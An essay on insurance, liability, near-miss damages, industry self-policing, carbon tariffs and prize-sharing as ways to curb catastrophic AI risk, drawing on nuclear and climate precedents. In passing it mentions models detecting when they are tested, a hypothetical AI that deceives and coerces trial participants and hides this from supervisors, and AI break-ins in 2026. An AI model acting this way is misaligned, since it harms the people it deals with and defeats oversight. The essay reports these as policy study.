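The effect of compulsory insurance on a company's care depends on which precautions the insurer can observe. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. The insurer can easily check whether the plant has a safety device and charge less if it has one. But the insurer may be unable to tell how well the company trains its operators, in which case the company has less reason to train them than if it were uninsured and stood to lose its own $200 million. AI insurers may face the same difficulty, since models increasingly detect when someone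 is testing them.

### The American limit on nuclear liability

In the early years of nuclear power, American electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the act settled who would be liable for an accident, made operators carry insurance and provided government help with losses above the insured amount. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the act capped the industry's liability at the maximum insurance it could get.

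By 2024 each plant had to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the owners of all the country's reactors would have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, including work on the ruined plant itself.

Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can price a rare disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they assess each reactor site carefully and have made a profit. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, has a state-approved monopoly, so its members can recover a large loss through many years of later premiums. But the insurers price only the losses they cover, and the cap protects them from the worst ones.

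Weil thinks the cap on nuclear liability makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so their rules can require some of the care that the cap discourages. He believes no such rules exist for advanced AI, and wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses.

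Insurers may not be willing or able to cover such losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that private insurers have limited capacity and that nuclear schemes also limit how long victims have to make a claim. It also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". An insurer can define a release of radiation fairly precisely, but it is harder to say when an AI system's bad advice becomes an accident.

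### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging AI companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He prefers a tax for climate change, because economists can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects the danger of releasing a new AI system to be hard to estimate in advance, but thinks courts can often trace the harm to one company afterwards.

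In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation for the harm they suffered.

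That award makes the company bear the full expected loss only if every release of such a dangerous system leads to a lawsuit. If one release in ten led to a lawsuit, the company would pay an average of $200 million for an expected loss of $2 billion, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. If one in a hundred did, the award would have to be $200 billion, which could bankrupt most companies and bring back Shavell's problem.

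Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if warnings are rare. The break-ins by AI systems in 2026 are some evidence that warnings occur. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, he also accepts that a company might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only if the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

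American law would have to change first. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the harm. There is also no precedent for charging a company for injuries that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, and legislatures could also announce the rules before the first accident.

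Another objection is that a jury cannot know whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.002%. Weil replies that regulators need such an estimate too, and have to make it before they have seen the system fail. That is fair, but regulators can apply one estimate to every company, whereas two juries might reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. This would restrain a company whose leaders thought the danger was imaginary, because they would have to convince the insurer too.

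Liability also misses part of the harm that companies do by racing. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI hurries in response and causes an accident. No court would hold Meta responsible, although its decision added to the risk. American victims also could not easily collect damages from a Chinese developer. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

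### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, in the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. The other operators feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. That year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect every member.

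Suppose an accident at any one of 50 companies would cost each of them $1 billion in lost business. A company that removes a 1% chance of an accident at its own plant saves itself an expected $10 million and saves the other 49 companies an expected $490 million in total. Its own savings may not be enough to make it careful, but the other companies have a strong reason to pay for inspecting it.

They also had a way to punish a company that refused. The commentator Jack Devanney writes that although no law created INPO, a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also calls Price-Anderson a "suicide pact", because it made the plants insure one another. Under the present rules, the owner of a well-run reactor could owe about $160 million for another operator's mistake.

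Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and gives INPO much of the credit for improving them. Plants also became more reliable, according to the industry's figures. In 1980, the average plant had about seven emergency shutdowns a year and reactors produced 56% of their maximum output. Shutdowns had fallen to about one a year by 1990, and output had risen to 88% of the maximum by 2000. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, although such accidents are too rare for this to prove much.

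Others dispute the improvement or its cause. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, accused the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of exaggerating its progress, and found that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. That is stronger evidence of a slow regulator than of worse-run plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements with whatever safety culture the industry had, and notes that regulation and enforcement grew after the accident. INPO and the stricter rules came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

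The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner's directors to change the management. The company's two most senior executives soon left.

AI companies lack several things that made this possible. Most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor and close a plant for repairs without losing customers. An AI company that stops work may fall behind its competitors. AI companies also depend on one another less. After the break-ins of 2026, Google released new models while Anthropic delayed one, and a customer worried about one company's system could buy another's. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to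 admit resemble INPO's inspectors, but a company that refused them would not lose its licence or its insurance.

Biology laboratories are even less like nuclear operators. Universities, companies and governments in many countries run them, and an accident at one does not necessarily threaten the income of the rest. A leak can also be hard to trace. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19, which killed millions of people, came from a laboratory, so laboratories have no clear culprit to discipline.

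### Tariffs against free riders

Countries have no insurer that could refuse to cover them, but their trading partners can impose tariffs on them. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed that members of a climate agreement set a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. This resembles the trade rule in the Montreal Protocol, but applies to all goods.

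Nordhaus estimated that without such a penalty, the carbon prices that selfish countries chose would average about 12% of the best price. He then calculated what the United States would gain or lose from joining a club of rich countries with a price of $25 a tonne, in billions of dollars a year:

| | Joins | Stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

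Without a tariff, the United States avoids nearly $12 billion of costs by staying out and still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. With the tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings in $36.7 billion because it can tax imports from countries that remain outside.

That second figure assumes, as Nordhaus's model does, that a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it and that nobody retaliates. The trade war of 2025, in which China answered American tariffs with its own, makes this hard to rely on. But even if the United States gained nothing from its tariffs on outsiders, joining the club would leave it $7.4 billion a year better off than staying out, provided that outsiders did not impose tariffs of their own.

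Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. No region joined the climate club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, most or all joined even when the tariff was very low. At $100, some stayed out even with a tariff of 10%, the highest he tried. Tariffs can therefore support a moderate carbon price more easily than the several hundred dollars a tonne that some recent estimates of climate damage would justify.

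The European Union has tried a narrower version. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in producing them. The EU subtracts any carbon price already paid abroad. Once the charge reaches its full level, an importer will owe €45 a tonne if carbon costs €75 a tonne in Europe and €30 in the exporting country. The exporting government can collect that €45 instead by raising its own carbon price.

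By late 2026 the charge had shown that a large economy could introduce such a measure despite objections from India and a complaint by Russia at the World Trade Organization. There was little evidence of its effect on emissions, since importers will not start buying certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027 and the charge reaches its full level only in 2034. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law to create one. The timing fits the theory, but both governments had been planning carbon markets for years.

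A club is less useful against a country that hopes to win a race to powerful AI. A loss of $15.6 billion a year is large compared with the cost of cutting emissions but tiny compared with lasting military dominance. A climate club still does some good if a few countries stay out, but one country that builds a dangerous system could defeat the purpose of an AI club. Cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips would be a stronger penalty than a tariff, but it would work only if the country could not make its own.

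### Sharing the prize

In David Tan's model of a race between two countries, each deploys early because the loser gets almost nothing. Tan's paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also calculates what share of the prize the loser would have to receive to end this. If E is the expected loss from a disaster to each country and I is the cost of building the system, the share is:

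S = E / (I + 2E)

If each country faces an expected loss of 20 and the leader also pays 1 to build, their combined cost is 41, of which the leader bears 21 and the follower 20. If the follower gets the same proportion of the prize, 20/41 or about 49%, both countries break even at the same prize value, which is also where the project becomes worthwhile for the two together. With a 10% chance of disaster, the leader then waits until the prize is worth 45.6. Without sharing, it deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 1.1.

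This is higher than the 39% that made a country let its rival win in the earlier example. There the prize was only 10, and a country that joined the race had only an even chance of winning.

Tan concludes that the share must depend on how bad a disaster would be. This matters little when the expected loss is much larger than the building cost. Increasing the expected loss from 20 to 200 raises the share only from 48.8% to 49.9%, and the share never reaches 50%. Countries that disagreed about the danger could therefore agree on a nearly equal split. But at exactly 50%, each would prefer the other to pay for building, so both might wait even when the system was safe. The winner must give away more when there are more rivals. By the same reasoning, the winner among ten would keep only about a tenth of the prize.

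For a promise to share the gains from AI to slow the race, rivals must also expect the winner to keep it. Tan mentions a "windfall clause", an advance commitment to share extraordinary profits from AI. A government could enforce one on its own companies through taxes, or the companies could exchange shares before anyone knew who would win. But no court could make a country share the power that a superintelligence gave it.

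### Whether liability must be twice the loss

Tan also considers making the leader pay a liability if its system causes a disaster. He concludes that without any sharing, the liability must be twice D, the loss a disaster would cause each country. His algebra is correct for a leader that expects its rival to deploy, because such a leader ignores even its own loss and the liability has to cover both countries' losses. If D is 200 and the chance of disaster is 10%, a liability of 400 makes the leader wait until the prize is worth 45.6. A liability of 200 makes it wait only until 23.3, the point at which it would break even with no liability.

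The doubling does not always apply. A leader whose rival would hold back already counts its own loss, so a liability of 200 is enough to make it wait until 45.6. A liability of 400 would make it wait until 67.8, which is too cautious for the two countries together. The calculation also covers only those two countries, so if a disaster harmed the whole world, the liability would have to include everyone else's losses too.

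Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He suggests that developers put money in a separate account before they deploy, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on a court surviving the catastrophe.

It also needs less money than his formula suggests. The formula assumes that the leader pays only if its system fails, which happens one time in ten. Losing 40 for certain would deter the leader as much as a 10% chance of losing 400. If the prize were 10, losing slightly more than 8 would be enough, because the leader expects to gain only 8 by going first. But somebody must be able to hold the money and refuse the certificate. A government can do this to a company, but no one can do it to a government without its consent.

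### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | A payer with enough money | A visible warning | Few members | Enforceable promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after a disaster | Yes | No | No | No, but courts must survive |
| Damages for near misses | Yes, but for smaller sums | Yes | No | No, but courts must accept them |
| Policing within an industry | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: members must fear expulsion |
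| Tariffs on non-members | No | No | No, but large economies must join | Yes: members must impose the tariffs |
| Sharing the prize | Yes: the winner | No | Yes, since each extra rival takes a share | Yes |
| Money held in advance | Yes | No | No | Yes: someone must be able to keep the money |

Taxes and tariffs suit climate change because emissions are easy to measure and a club of countries can grow without including every country. They suit dangerous biology less well. A university laboratory could start a pandemic that cost thousands of times what the university owns, so suing the university afterwards would achieve little. One alternative is to let only wealthy institutions do the work. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such a rule can shut out people who ought to be allowed to take part, such as a small, careful laboratory doing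 valuable work. Safety rules with inspections do not depend on a laboratory's wealth, but they do not make it pay for the remaining risk, so too many laboratories may still do dangerous work.

The leading AI companies are few and rich, and their systems have already caused accidents that people survived. Damages for near misses, insurance and mutual inspection could therefore make the companies more careful about disasters that begin with smaller failures. An extinction that came without warning would leave nobody to sue and no time for the industry to reform itself. Sharing the prize and holding a developer's money in advance can influence its decisions before such a disaster. A government could impose both measures on companies in its own country, but using either between the United States and China would require a promise that neither country can yet enforce.
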